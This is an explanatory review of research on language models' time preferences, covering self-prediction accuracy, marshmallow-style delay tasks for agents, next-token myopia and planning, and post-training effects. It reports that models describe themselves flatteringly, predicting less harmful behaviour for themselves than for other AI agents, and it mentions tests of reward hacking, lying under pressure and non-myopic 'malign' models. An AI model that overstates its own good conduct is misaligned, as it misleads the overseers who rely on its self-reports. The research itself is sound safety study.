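A model can describe itself accurately without self-knowledge. If every AI assistant gives in when users push back, a model that says "I sometimes give in" is right, but it could have learned this from text about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, designed a test that separates accuracy from self-knowledge. They ran nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations. The evaluations covered traits such as bias, reward hacking and lying under pressure, but not time preference.

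Each evaluation has many conditions. In the evaluation on giving in to users, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They asked the model to predict its rate in each condition and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. They then asked the model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means the predictions were unrelated to the behaviour and 1 means they tracked it perfectly.

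| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Asked about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Asked about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
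| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models described their own behaviour more accurately when they saw the exact questions. Even then, a model's answers about itself correlated about as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). The newest and largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, though the data could not rule out a small improvement.

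Asking models about themselves clearly made their answers more flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model that rates patience as a good trait might therefore also overstate how far ahead it looks.

The test measures whether a model can tell in which situations it misbehaves more often, but not whether it can tell that it misbehaves more than other models do. This limit matters for time preference. In an equivalent test for patience, a model would say at which delays and sums it takes the sooner reward. It could get this wrong and still be right that it is generally patient.

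### Three explanations of a stated horizon

A model that says it cares about the next fifty years might have some knowledge of its own tendencies, or it might be predicting what an AI assistant would say or imitating a thoughtful person. These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments could tell them apart.

| Explanation | What its stated horizon should match best | If training makes its choices less patient |
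|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Its own choices, better than other models' choices | The stated horizon gets shorter |
| Predicting an assistant | What it says about AI assistants in general | The stated horizon stays about the same |
| Imitating people | What it says about a typical person | The stated horizon stays about the same |

The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the features of each option. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from text about AI or people. Further training made the reports more accurate.

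It is unclear how far this extends to patience. The weights came from special training on narrow decisions, while a model's time preference, if it has one, comes from its ordinary training and affects many kinds of decision. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may be able to report something it computes while answering a single question, but not a tendency that only appears across many situations. A time horizon is such a tendency. If they are right, a model could correctly report that it would take $31 today over $85 next week and still be wrong about how patient it is in general.

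For the traits that Blandfort and Pawar tested, the evidence favours the idea that a model predicts what an assistant would do. The future-oriented answers that DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini gave as AI agents would also fit this idea, because many people expect an AI to be calm and calculating about money.

DeepSeek's claim that it modelled human impatience supports imitation instead, as does its choice of a switching point that it considered typical of people. But the claim is a self-description, and relying on it assumes that DeepSeek knows how it makes its choices. The choices themselves are more useful evidence. If the model imitated people by default, telling it to forget that it is an AI and answer as a human should change its choices little, and telling it to act as an AI should change them more. Mazyaki and colleagues used both instructions but had no plain version of the list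 for comparison, so they could not test this properly. A model may also do both, depending on the kind of question it recognises.

Neither their study nor the myopic-reward results compare a stated horizon with the model's behavior. The investment test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues doesn't either, because the researchers give the model a time horizon instead of asking for one. To make a direct comparison, researchers could ask each model how far ahead it cares, ask it the same about AI assistants and people, and then give it tasks in which it must give up something now to get a larger reward later.

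Retraining would be a stronger test, but it is harder to interpret. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models got better at predicting that behaviour. The training also changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before it. A researcher who trained a model in this way to describe its own time horizon would have to measure its choices again afterwards.

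## How models act when every step offers the smaller reward

In the Stanford marshmallow experiment of around 1970, a preschool child could eat one treat straight away or wait in a room with it and get two. Researchers at Carleton University adapted this test for AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps instead of answering once. Most of the agents waited for the second marshmallow. Nearly all the others had been assigned a role to play, such as a child who craves sweets, and many of them gave up at a point that no fixed discount rate could explain.

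### Twenty chances to stop

The task lasts 20 simulated minutes. At each step, the program reports how much time has passed, and the agent must answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns one point and ends the run, while waiting to the end earns two. No real time passes, so a minute is only a round of messages, and the points exist only in a log. The agent still acts on its choice, because if it waits, it has to make the same choice again at the next step.

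Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran the task 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, report 84,540 runs with models from eight families, none of them a current frontier model. Both studies varied four things:

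- **Age:** the agent plays a child, an adult or a senior, or has no age.
- **Attitude to sweets:** the agent craves them, likes them or feels neutral, or the prompt doesn't mention it.
- **Company:** the agent is alone or can see what other agents in its group chose.
- **Questions:** the agent either must or may put questions to itself before it answers.

In the Gemini study, 12.5% of agents ate the marshmallow at the first opportunity and 24.1% ate it at some point. Across the eight families, the figures were 6.2% and 17.6%. The 17.6% seems to be an average that weights every experimental condition equally, since the 14,025 marshmallows eaten come to 16.6% of all runs.

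### What a discount rate predicts

When n steps remain, an exponential discounter values the two marshmallows at 2γ^n, where γ is the share of value that survives each step, and waits if this is more than 1. A hyperbolic discounter values them at 2 / (1 + kn) and waits if k is below 1/n. The table shows how patient an agent has to be to wait.

| Steps left | Exponential: waits if γ per step is above | Hyperbolic: waits if k per step is below |
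|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.966 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.871 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

Waiting takes less patience with each step because less time remains. An agent with a γ of 0.95 would eat the marshmallow at the start, but it would wait if it joined the task with 13 minutes left. A consistent discounter therefore either eats at the first step or waits until the end. It has no reason to wait for a while and then eat, because one marshmallow later is never worth more to it than one marshmallow now.

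This holds for hyperbolic discounters too, even though their preferences can reverse. The dieter's preference reversed because the dessert came closer along with the health benefits. In the marshmallow task, the small reward is always immediate and only the large one comes closer.

Discounting at a fixed rate can't explain why a model would wait at first and then eat the marshmallow. In one of Bogdanov and colleagues' printed examples, GPT-4o-mini, playing an adult who was neutral about sweets, waited alone until minute 17 and then ate it. Waiting at the start implies a discount factor γ above 0.966 per minute, but eating with three minutes left implies a γ below 0.794. About half of the marshmallows in the Gemini study, and almost two thirds across the eight families, were eaten after the first opportunity.

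It is also a poor explanation for eating at the first step, at least if the agents take the 20 minutes literally. A k of 0.05 per minute is 72 per day, more than 5,000 times the human figure of 0.013 that Rios-Sialer and colleagues use for comparison. Even an agent with a k of 2.7 per day, the minimum implied by Qwen3-4B's choice of $31 today over $620 next week, would value the two marshmallows at about 1.93 and wait. An agent might count rounds of messages instead of minutes, but nobody knows how to convert its questionnaire score into a rate per step.

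### Roles explain most of the eating

To compare the conditions, both studies estimate a hazard, which is the chance that an agent still waiting at a given minute eats at that minute. If 100 agents are still waiting at minute 5 and two of them eat, the hazard is 2%. The model is:

log(hazard / (1 − hazard)) = baseline for that minute + effects of the agent's conditions

The separate baseline for each minute lets the hazard rise or fall freely over time. The effects are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means a condition doubles the odds of eating at any given minute, and a ratio below 1 means it lowers them.

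| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight families |
|---|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior instead of adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Likes sweets instead of craving them | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Neutral about sweets instead of craving them | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Must ask itself questions instead of may | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Alone instead of seeing other agents | 0.78 | 0.99 |

If an adult agent has a hazard of 0.1%, an odds ratio of 66.3 gives an otherwise identical child agent a hazard of about 6%. Over several minutes, that adds up to a large difference. When the researchers removed both the age and the attitude to sweets, almost every agent in both studies waited to the end.

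The overall rate of 24.1% is therefore weak evidence of how patient Gemini is. It is an average over the roles the researchers chose, and would have been lower if they had left out the child. An agent that eats the marshmallow as a child who craves sweets may be playing the part well. The same problem applies to the questionnaire personas, but their effects were much smaller.

In an earlier experiment, GPT-4's choice changed with the age of the child it was asked to play. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) had it play Janice, who could have one candy now or two in two hours. GPT-4 took the one candy when Janice was two, waited when she was five, and gave mixed answers when she was three. Each answer was a single hypothetical choice, and there were ten answers for each age. GPT-4 was more inclined to wait when the delay was 15 minutes,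 as in the original experiment with children.

Near-complete waiting without a role isn't clear evidence of patience either. The marshmallow experiment is famous, so a model may have learned from its training text that waiting counts as success. The prompt at each step also includes the agent's earlier answers. After ten rounds of "I wait", another "I wait" is the obvious continuation of the text, whether or not the model compares the rewards again. Starting some agents at minute 10 without a history, and describing the rewards as something other than marshmallows, would help separate these explanations.

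### Forced questions made agents less patient

Making Gemini agents question themselves before each decision made them less likely to wait, contrary to what Manakina and colleagues expected. Of the agents that had to use the question tool, 74.1% waited to the end, compared with 77.6% of those that could choose whether to use it. The difference was already visible at the first opportunity, when 13.6% of the first group and 11.4% of the second ate the marshmallow. Across the eight families, the effect was in the same direction but smaller.

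Both studies suggest that making agents question themselves draws their attention to the marshmallow. This would fit experiments in which children waited less time when they thought about how the treat would taste. Alternatively, the questions may give the agent more room to develop its role, so that it plays a child who craves sweets more convincingly. The agents' stated reasons don't show which explanation is right. When explaining why they ate, agents that had to question themselves cited impulse slightly less often than those that didn't (35.6% against 39.4%) and a weighing of costs and benefits slightly more often (36.1% against 32.6%).

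Whatever the cause, more reasoning did not bring more patience here, just as it had not for Qwen3-4B.

### Does it matter what other agents do?

Being alone lowered Gemini's odds of eating by about a fifth, and Manakina and colleagues conclude that seeing other agents makes a model more likely to give in. Bogdanov and colleagues found practically no effect across eight model families (odds ratio 0.99, p = 0.514).

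The larger study seems to include the smaller one's data, since both report exactly 15 invalid runs and nearly the same number of marshmallows eaten by Gemini. If so, the other seven models must have leaned slightly the other way, cancelling Gemini's effect. That makes it more likely that the effect is particular to Gemini than that one of the studies is wrong.

The effect is also small in absolute terms. Among Gemini agents, 76.3% waited to the end when alone and 75.4% when they could see others. The odds ratio makes the effect look larger because it compares agents with the same role. Most roles make an agent either very likely to wait or very likely to eat, so seeing others could change what only a few agents do.

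An average over all groups may also hide a real influence from the other agents, because an agent has a reason to wait when the others wait and to eat when they eat. Neither study's hazard model includes what the other agents had done so far. Researchers could test for imitation by scripting the other agents and varying how many of them eat.

### The reasons agents gave

Bogdanov and colleagues collected the last passage of reasoning before each marshmallow was eaten. Two researchers sorted 100 of these passages by hand into seven kinds of reason, and Gemini 3.0 Flash then sorted the whole collection. The table shows the result for the 13,780 passages that fitted one of the seven.

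| Reason for eating | Share |
|---|---|
| Impulse or craving | 37.4% |
| Weighing costs and benefits | 34.4% |
| What the agent should or may do | 12.8% |
| Tiredness or boredom | 10.6% |
| What other agents did | 2.5% |
| Confusion about the rules | 1.6% |
| A special opportunity | 0.8% |

The reasons for taking the smaller reward changed over the run. Impulse fell from 42.6% of them in the first six steps to 16.0% in the last six, while cost-benefit reasons rose to 42.4% and tiredness to 19.7%. The rise in cost-benefit reasons is strange, because the case for waiting is strongest near the end. With two minutes left, an agent can double its reward by waiting a tenth of the original delay.

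Tiredness as a reason is just as hard to take literally, because nothing in the task wears an agent out the way 18 minutes in a room might wear out a person. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models learned from human writing how people describe giving in, and reproduce those descriptions in similar situations. The results for different roles fit this explanation. Agents playing a child gave impulse as their reason 53.8% of the time, while those playing a senior mostly weighed costs and benefits (63.8%). Both ate far more often than agents playing an adult, so the role affected the stated reason as well as the choice.

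Being able to see other agents affected the agents' explanations more than their choices. Agents that could see others mentioned them in 5.0% of cases and mentioned tiredness less often than agents that were alone (7.7% versus 13.4%).

The study also reports that agents whose reasoning was more elaborate contradicted themselves more often, for example by writing both that they should wait and that they would eat. This is weak evidence against long reasoning. The contradiction rate rose only from 0.43% in the least elaborate quarter of passages to 1.89% in the most elaborate quarter. The measure of elaborateness also counts words such as "but", "although" and "if", which are more likely to appear in a passage that mentions both sides.

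### Small errors over twenty steps

A run ends the first time an agent eats, so rare mistakes add up. If an agent has a 1% chance of eating by accident at each step, it has an 18% chance of doing so at some point in 20 steps. Accidents alone would then produce about the overall rate for the eight families, even if the agents had no impatience.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* offers a way to think about such errors, because its choice model estimates them separately from discounting. Nobody has fitted this model to the marshmallow runs, but each kind of error would leave a different trace in them:

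- **Random lapses** would keep the hazard the same at every step.
- **Imprecise comparison** of the two rewards would make a discounter's hazard fall over time, because the later reward becomes more clearly better as it approaches.
- **Decisions that consider only the next step** would always favour eating, which pays a point now while waiting pays nothing. An agent that decided this way just 5% of the time would eat in 64% of runs.
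- **A habit of repeating** would make eating rarer after the first few rounds of waiting.

The models' actual hazards, meaning their chance of eating at each step if they hadn't already, followed different patterns. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku rarely ate, and GPT-4o-mini accounts for only 15 of the 13,780 passages. Gemini's hazard was highest at the start and low afterwards, which would fit imprecise comparison, a habit of repeating earlier answers, or a role that affects the first answer most.

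Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's Devstral Small ate more at the start and again in the last six minutes. Neither discounting nor random lapses would produce the late rise. These models may lose track of the goal as the conversation grows longer, or they may be acting out fatigue, which they mentioned more often than the other models did. Some agents may also misread the rules, since confusion about the rules appeared mainly late in the run, when an agent might treat the right to eat as already earned.

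### Patient agents that look impatient

An agent can also take the smaller reward because it can't estimate the larger one accurately. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that an agent with no time preference can behave like a hyperbolic discounter if its forecasts of the future are noisy.

In their model, the agent imagines what a future reward will be worth and gets an estimate that is right on average but noisy. The further away the reward, the noisier the estimate. A sensible agent doesn't fully trust a noisy estimate, so it moves its guess towards what such rewards are usually worth. If that usual value is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, its average guess is:

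perceived value = true value / (1 + αt)

Here t is the delay and α is the variance that the noise gains per unit of time, divided by the variance of the rewards. This is the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k. If α is 0.1 per step, a reward of 2 that is 20 steps away looks like 0.67 on average, so the agent usually takes a reward of 1 now. An observer who recorded its choices would estimate a k of 0.1 per step, even though the agent has no time preference and would say so if asked.

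A model that describes itself as patient and then takes a small early reward may therefore have described its aims correctly but misjudged the consequences. Better information about the future would make a model that misjudges consequences more patient, but it would not change one that truly cares less about later rewards. Gabaix and Laibson cite monkeys that discounted later rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all when the same delays were part of a foraging task. They also cite people who chose more patiently when they had an hour to think before deciding.

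Poor foresight probably explains little of the marshmallow results, because the prompt states both rewards and the exact waiting time. Forced questions may have failed to help because there was nothing to find out. Giving up late can be reasonable when the waiting time is unknown. For example, someone waiting for a bus without a timetable may conclude after an hour that it isn't coming. This reason doesn't apply to the agents, which always had the exact time remaining.

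Foresight matters more when an agent has to work out the consequences for itself. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model answer questions by following links through a network of facts. Some first moves were traps that looked best immediately but led away from the answer. The model often chose these traps when it took the best-looking move at each step, and also when it kept several promising paths open. It chose them much less often when it simulated a few moves ahead. When the researchers forced a correct first move, all three methods did about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all three failed.

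The task doesn't reward getting something early, so the bad first moves can't reflect a preference for the present. Wang, Wu and colleagues also argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning is short-sighted in the same way. That is less certain, because their short-sighted method uses a rule that evaluates only the next move, while a model that reasons freely can write out a plan first.

### Job offers and shared resources

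The marshmallow task always offers twice as much for the same wait, so it resembles a single item on a questionnaire. Job search gives a finer measure of discounting. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open models, mostly with 7 to 27 billion parameters, accept or reject a series of job offers, and inferred the models' discounting from the offers they rejected.

In a simple version, each period brings an offer of either $10 or $20 per period for life, with equal probability, and a searcher without a job earns nothing. Accepting $10 ends the search, while rejecting it gives up income now for the chance of twice as much later. A searcher who maximises discounted income rejects the $10 if γ is above 2/3 per period and accepts it if γ is lower. With a wider range of offers, the lowest wage that a model accepts gives a closer estimate of γ.

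Cook and colleagues found that the models' choices in this task were harder to reconcile with any consistent preference than their choices in one-off games about dividing money. The inferred preferences were also more fragile, although Cook and colleagues describe the discounting as stable when prompts were tightly controlled. They also found that newer models often identified well-known economic problems and used the textbook solution, so the choices may reflect knowledge of job search rather than patience.

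A more direct check would give the same model both a questionnaire and a task, as the study of imperfect decision-making did for social and environmental preferences with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. One of its games involves a tradeoff over time, because two players draw on a shared stock that regrows but collapses permanently if they take too much. All three models gave the other player's payoff about as much weight as their own in the questionnaires, but almost none in the games. In the last round, when there was no future left to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than expected from their questionnaire answers, so poor planning can't fully explain the difference.

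Neither marshmallow study included a questionnaire about time preferences, so we don't know whether the agents that ate early would also have chosen $31 today over $85 next week. The simplest test would be to describe the whole task to an agent, ask whether it would wait all 20 minutes, and then give it the task.

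## Whether patient answers can come from a process that looks one step ahead

A system that chooses each word only to fit the text so far can still write "I would wait for the $100", because it doesn't have to give anything up to write the sentence. A patient answer alone therefore doesn't show that the system gives up rewards now to get larger ones later.

### How a next-word predictor writes a patient answer

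Suppose the training text contains many letters from careful savers, and 80% of the savers who discuss a choice between money now and more money later say they would wait. When a prompt resembles one of those letters, a good next-word predictor will write "wait" with about 80% probability. If the prompt resembles a gambler's diary, the same model will probably write that it wants the money now.

A long answer with reasons and a savings plan needs nothing more in principle, because the probability of a whole passage is a product of next-token probabilities:

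P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

In pre-training, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the penalty for a passage is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. A model with unlimited capacity would get the lowest total by predicting each token as well as possible. Real models have limited capacity, so they may have to predict some tokens less well to predict others better.

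### Looking ahead, serving later words and steering towards them

People who disagree about whether next-word predictors are myopic often mean different things by "myopic". They may be asking how far ahead the model computes, whether it gives up accuracy on the next word for accuracy on later ones, or whether it chooses words for their consequences.

Looking ahead can help a model even when it is scored only on the next word. To predict the next move in the record of a chess game, a model may need to work out how the opponent would reply. Such a model looks ahead only to get its current prediction right.

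Training also shapes the computation at earlier tokens to help predict later ones. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the computation at each token can use results from earlier tokens. When the model predicts a later token badly, training adjusts the earlier computation too. For example, models start to retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as the name appears, even though the next word is probably "is". If the model has little spare capacity, retrieving these facts early may make its prediction of "is" slightly worse.

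None of this gives the model a reason to influence what comes later. During pre-training, the next word comes from the existing text whatever the model predicted. If the text reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and the model predicts "was", its next prediction still follows "is". A prediction therefore can't make later ones easier.

The word "this" might appear 10,000 times in the training text and be followed just once by a strange string of symbols and then a long row of a's. A model that steered towards predictable text would write the strange string after "this" far more often than one time in 10,000, because the a's that come next are easy to predict. Pre-training would penalise it for doing so. Looking for this behaviour could test whether a model steers towards predictable text, but the experimenter would have to search an enormous body of text for a suitable string.

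The argument is weaker when a model's output affects its training, as it does in reinforcement learning or when the training text includes the model's own writing. Even without such feedback, a model whose predictions don't take their consequences into account can write the plans of a character who cares about consequences, in which case the patience belongs to the character rather than the model.

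### How much early computation serves later words

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much models prepare for later words. A model might compute something useless for the current prediction because it will help with later ones, which they call pre-caching. Or whatever helps with the current word might also happen to help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs.

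To separate the two, they trained a "myopic" version of GPT-2, a small early model. Training never adjusted this version's earlier computation to reduce errors on later words, though the model could still use the results of that computation. The table shows the average penalty per token (lower is better).

| Version of GPT-2 | Penalty per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
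| Myopic training, using the ordinary model's earlier results | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier results | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 between ordinary and myopic training means that the myopic model gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower on average (a geometric mean). Removing access to earlier results hurt predictions far more, so most of the usefulness of those results came from breadcrumbs. The third row comes closest to measuring how much accuracy on the next token GPT-2 lost by preparing for later ones. When a separate model supplied the earlier results and each step had only to predict the next token, the penalty fell by only 0.02, so the loss was very small.

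Models learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. In one artificial task, a small transformer received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to output a sum of sines of the previous ten. It could do this well only by calculating each sine when the number arrived. With ordinary training, its error was as low as 0.003. The myopic version's error stayed near 1, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching mattered more in larger language models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

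Developers can train models to look further ahead by having them predict several tokens at once. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduced short-sighted computation only modestly. In *LightMTP* (2026), models that anticipated later tokens better eventually became worse at predicting the next one. This tradeoff between accuracy on the next token and accuracy on later ones depends on the training method developers choose, and is unrelated to how the model would choose between $60 now and $100 later.

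### Planning for a word that comes later

Someone who writes "an" before "accountant" must already have some idea of the noun. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used such cases to test Qwen3 models for planning. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of the later word that both causes the model to write that word and changes the preceding words to fit it.

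The models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The smallest ones always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Hanna and Ameisen found features (patterns of activity) inside this model that represented "accountant" before it wrote "a" or "an". Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely.

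Rhyming couplets require the model to look further ahead, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme in the larger models by altering features at the end of the first line. But the new second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original second line did. The models seemed to write most of the line first, then look back for the required sound near the end.

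Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more planning in 23 models, some with as few as a billion parameters. When they steered Gemma 2 9B from a rhyme with "wing" to one with "light", the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line and the final rhyming word, then had each model complete what was left. In every model, the completion belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the middle of the line had been leading towards that rhyme.

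The two results may partly reflect where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues mostly altered the last word of the first line, which may work much like replacing that word in the prompt. Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked instead at the line break, after the model has read the first line but before it writes the second. In the larger models of three families, a probe (a simple classifier trained on internal activations) could predict the coming rhyme from that position. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even though the probe could detect the rhyme at the line break.

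Lookahead also depends on the kind of text. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models looked further ahead when the task required it, and kept information about correct continuations they did not write. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that the signal for later tokens fell sharply with distance but grew stronger as the model generated more text.

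All these experiments concern how models compute their output. In the accountant example, "an" is the best next word because "accountant" is likely to follow, so the model gives up nothing by planning. It could plan in the same way when writing the speech of someone who wants the money today. To show a preference, an experiment would need cases where the best next word leads to a worse result later.

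### Does a model avoid words that lead to bad text?

In 2022, two researchers tested whether a language model's choice of next token depends on the text that would follow it. They compared four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions, with the original GPT-3 models. Each prompt told the model to choose between options A and B with equal probability. One option was helpful and the other contained profanity or false claims. The researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Both letters are harmless, so a model that avoided the letter of the worse option might be avoiding the text that would follow it.

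Across more than 1,000 prompts, three of the four InstructGPT models noticeably favoured the letter of the helpful option. When both options were of the same kind, the models gave the two letters nearly equal probabilities. The prompts came from about 32 sets of options and 25 templates, so they were less varied than their number suggests.

They first took the result as a sign of non-myopia, then noticed a simpler explanation. The letter "A" is next to the offensive text in the prompt, and the extra training may have made the models avoid anything close to such text, regardless of what they would have to write next.

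Their follow-up design uses two kinds of prompt. In one, the letter is a complete answer. In the other, a coin toss decides which sentence someone will say, so the model is likely to write out the whole sentence after the letter. The measure of interest is:

extra avoidance = avoidance when the sentence follows − avoidance when the letter is enough

If a model picks the helpful option 70% of the time with both kinds of prompt, the extra avoidance is zero, and nearby offensive words could explain its choices. If the figures are 85% and 70%, the expected continuation seems to affect its choices. The design also includes pairs of equally offensive or equally harmless options, and reverses the order of the options. The prompts must not ask the model to be polite, because then even a pure next-word predictor would predict polite text. The researchers had begun this experiment when they described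 it, but had no results yet.

Even a clear difference would leave room for doubt. People probably avoid a rude sentence more when they have to say it aloud than when they only have to name its letter. A model that had learned this pattern from text would show the same difference without giving anything up for the sake of later words.

### Playing a prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The other test replaces the offensive sentence with a number. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

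| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that discounts exponentially should cooperate if its discount factor, γ, is above 0.5 per round and defect if γ is lower. A learner that counts only the current reward has a γ of 0, so it should always defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

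The test used very simple learners, not language models. Ordinary learners with a γ of 0 almost always passed. Many failed once the experimenters added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Cooperators earn more over time, so the outer loop could favour them even though each learner trained only on its current reward. Moving the learners between copies of the game largely solved this, because the benefit of cooperating then went to whichever learner played that copy next.

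Q-learning failed without any outer loop. It keeps a running estimate of the immediate reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last action, cooperating usually followed cooperating and earned 0, while defecting usually followed defecting and earned −0.5. This brought the two estimates closer together, although defecting would have earned a higher reward in any given round.

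So even a choice that is carried out, not just stated, can look patient when the process behind it counts only immediate reward. The learner gave up 0.5 round after round and gained from it later, but it never counted the later gain as a reason to cooperate.

The self-play test remains a proposal for language models. An experimenter could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. The experimenter could instead fine-tune the model on the game, rewarding only the current round, and see whether it keeps cooperating. Under the proposal, continued cooperation would be fairly strong evidence that the model is malign and a reason for extreme caution in using it. That goes too far, because a Q-learner with two estimates and no intentions can fail the same test. The experimenter would at least need a training method under which simple learners pass the test.

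Imitation is a harder problem. The training text contains many people who plan ahead and a good deal of advice to cooperate when a game repeats, so a model that cooperates may be writing what such a person would do. One suggested remedy is to run the test on unfamiliar material, perhaps in an invented language, and to check separately that the material is unfamiliar to the model. The model would also have to show that it understood the rewards, since otherwise defecting could just be a mistake. But a model that understands the rewards may recognise the prisoner's dilemma from the numbers alone, even in an invented language.

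## How post-training changes the measured horizon

A few minutes of training can change a model's answers about time from impatient to patient. The effect of ordinary post-training is much less clear, because most comparisons change several things at once. In the comparison that comes closest to being controlled, an update to a small Qwen model left its default choices almost unchanged, but under some deadlines its answers came to depend on which option was listed first.

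### What a fair comparison needs

To show that a training step changed a model's patience, researchers would have to ask the same model the same questions before and after that step, with the options in both orders. The order matters because training can change which position or label a model favours, a problem that also affected the results in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*

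Comparisons between generations of GPT or Claude don't isolate the effect of a single training step. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Goli and Singh tested, for example, differ in much more than one step. Comparisons between developers have the same problem. In *Sparks of Rationality*, the Llama models often responded to delay and extra money in a more orderly way than Qwen3-4B or a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, but any part of the models' training could explain that.

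A better approach is to compare a base model, which has had only pre-training, with the chat model made from it. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, describes two difficulties with this. First, Meta's chat models have gone through instruction tuning, learning from human feedback, safety filtering and training on output formats. Meta doesn't release the versions in between, so a difference between the base and chat models can't be traced to any one step. Second, base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the experimenters had both versions continue a series of numbers instead of answering the questions used in the rest of the study.

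A test of patience would have the same difficulties. A base model asked to choose between $60 now and $100 in 90 days might continue with another question instead of answering. An experimenter could write the choice as an unfinished sentence and compare the probabilities of "now" and "later", but would then have to test the chat model in the same unusual format.

### Two versions of Qwen3-4B

The original Qwen3-4B is a hybrid model that can reason at length before answering or answer directly. In July 2025, Alibaba announced that it would abandon this design and train separate models for reasoning and for answering directly, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba Launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and Breaks Away from Hybrid Reasoning*. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is the later version that only answers directly.

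Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave both versions their investment test. When the prompt gave no deadline, the original chose the ten-year investment 99% of the time when it answered directly and 97% when it reasoned first. The later version chose it 96% of the time. The original uses the same weights in both modes, so the difference between them can only come from the reasoning. Comparing the two versions when both answer directly shows the effect of the update.

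The percentages are similar, but the update could still have tripled the model's discount rate. Even the smallest ten-year sum offered a return of about 18.5% a year (17% if compounded continuously), so a chooser would have accepted it every time whether its discount rate was 5% or 15% a year.

The versions differed much more when the prompt gave a deadline. With a two-year deadline, the share of choices for the ten-year investment fell from 82% to 50%, and the share of pairs with the same answer in both orders fell from 65% to 0%. Each deadline had 48 such pairs. The published percentages imply the following counts for the two versions when both answered directly.

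| Deadline | Original: six-month in both orders | Original: ten-year in both orders | Original: answer changed | 2507: six-month in both orders | 2507: ten-year in both orders | 2507: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 | 3 | 34 | 15 | 0 | 33 |
| 3 months | 15 | 0 | 33 | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 months | 35 | 0 | 13 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 3 | 8 | 37 | 3 | 0 | 45 |
| 2 years | 0 | 31 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
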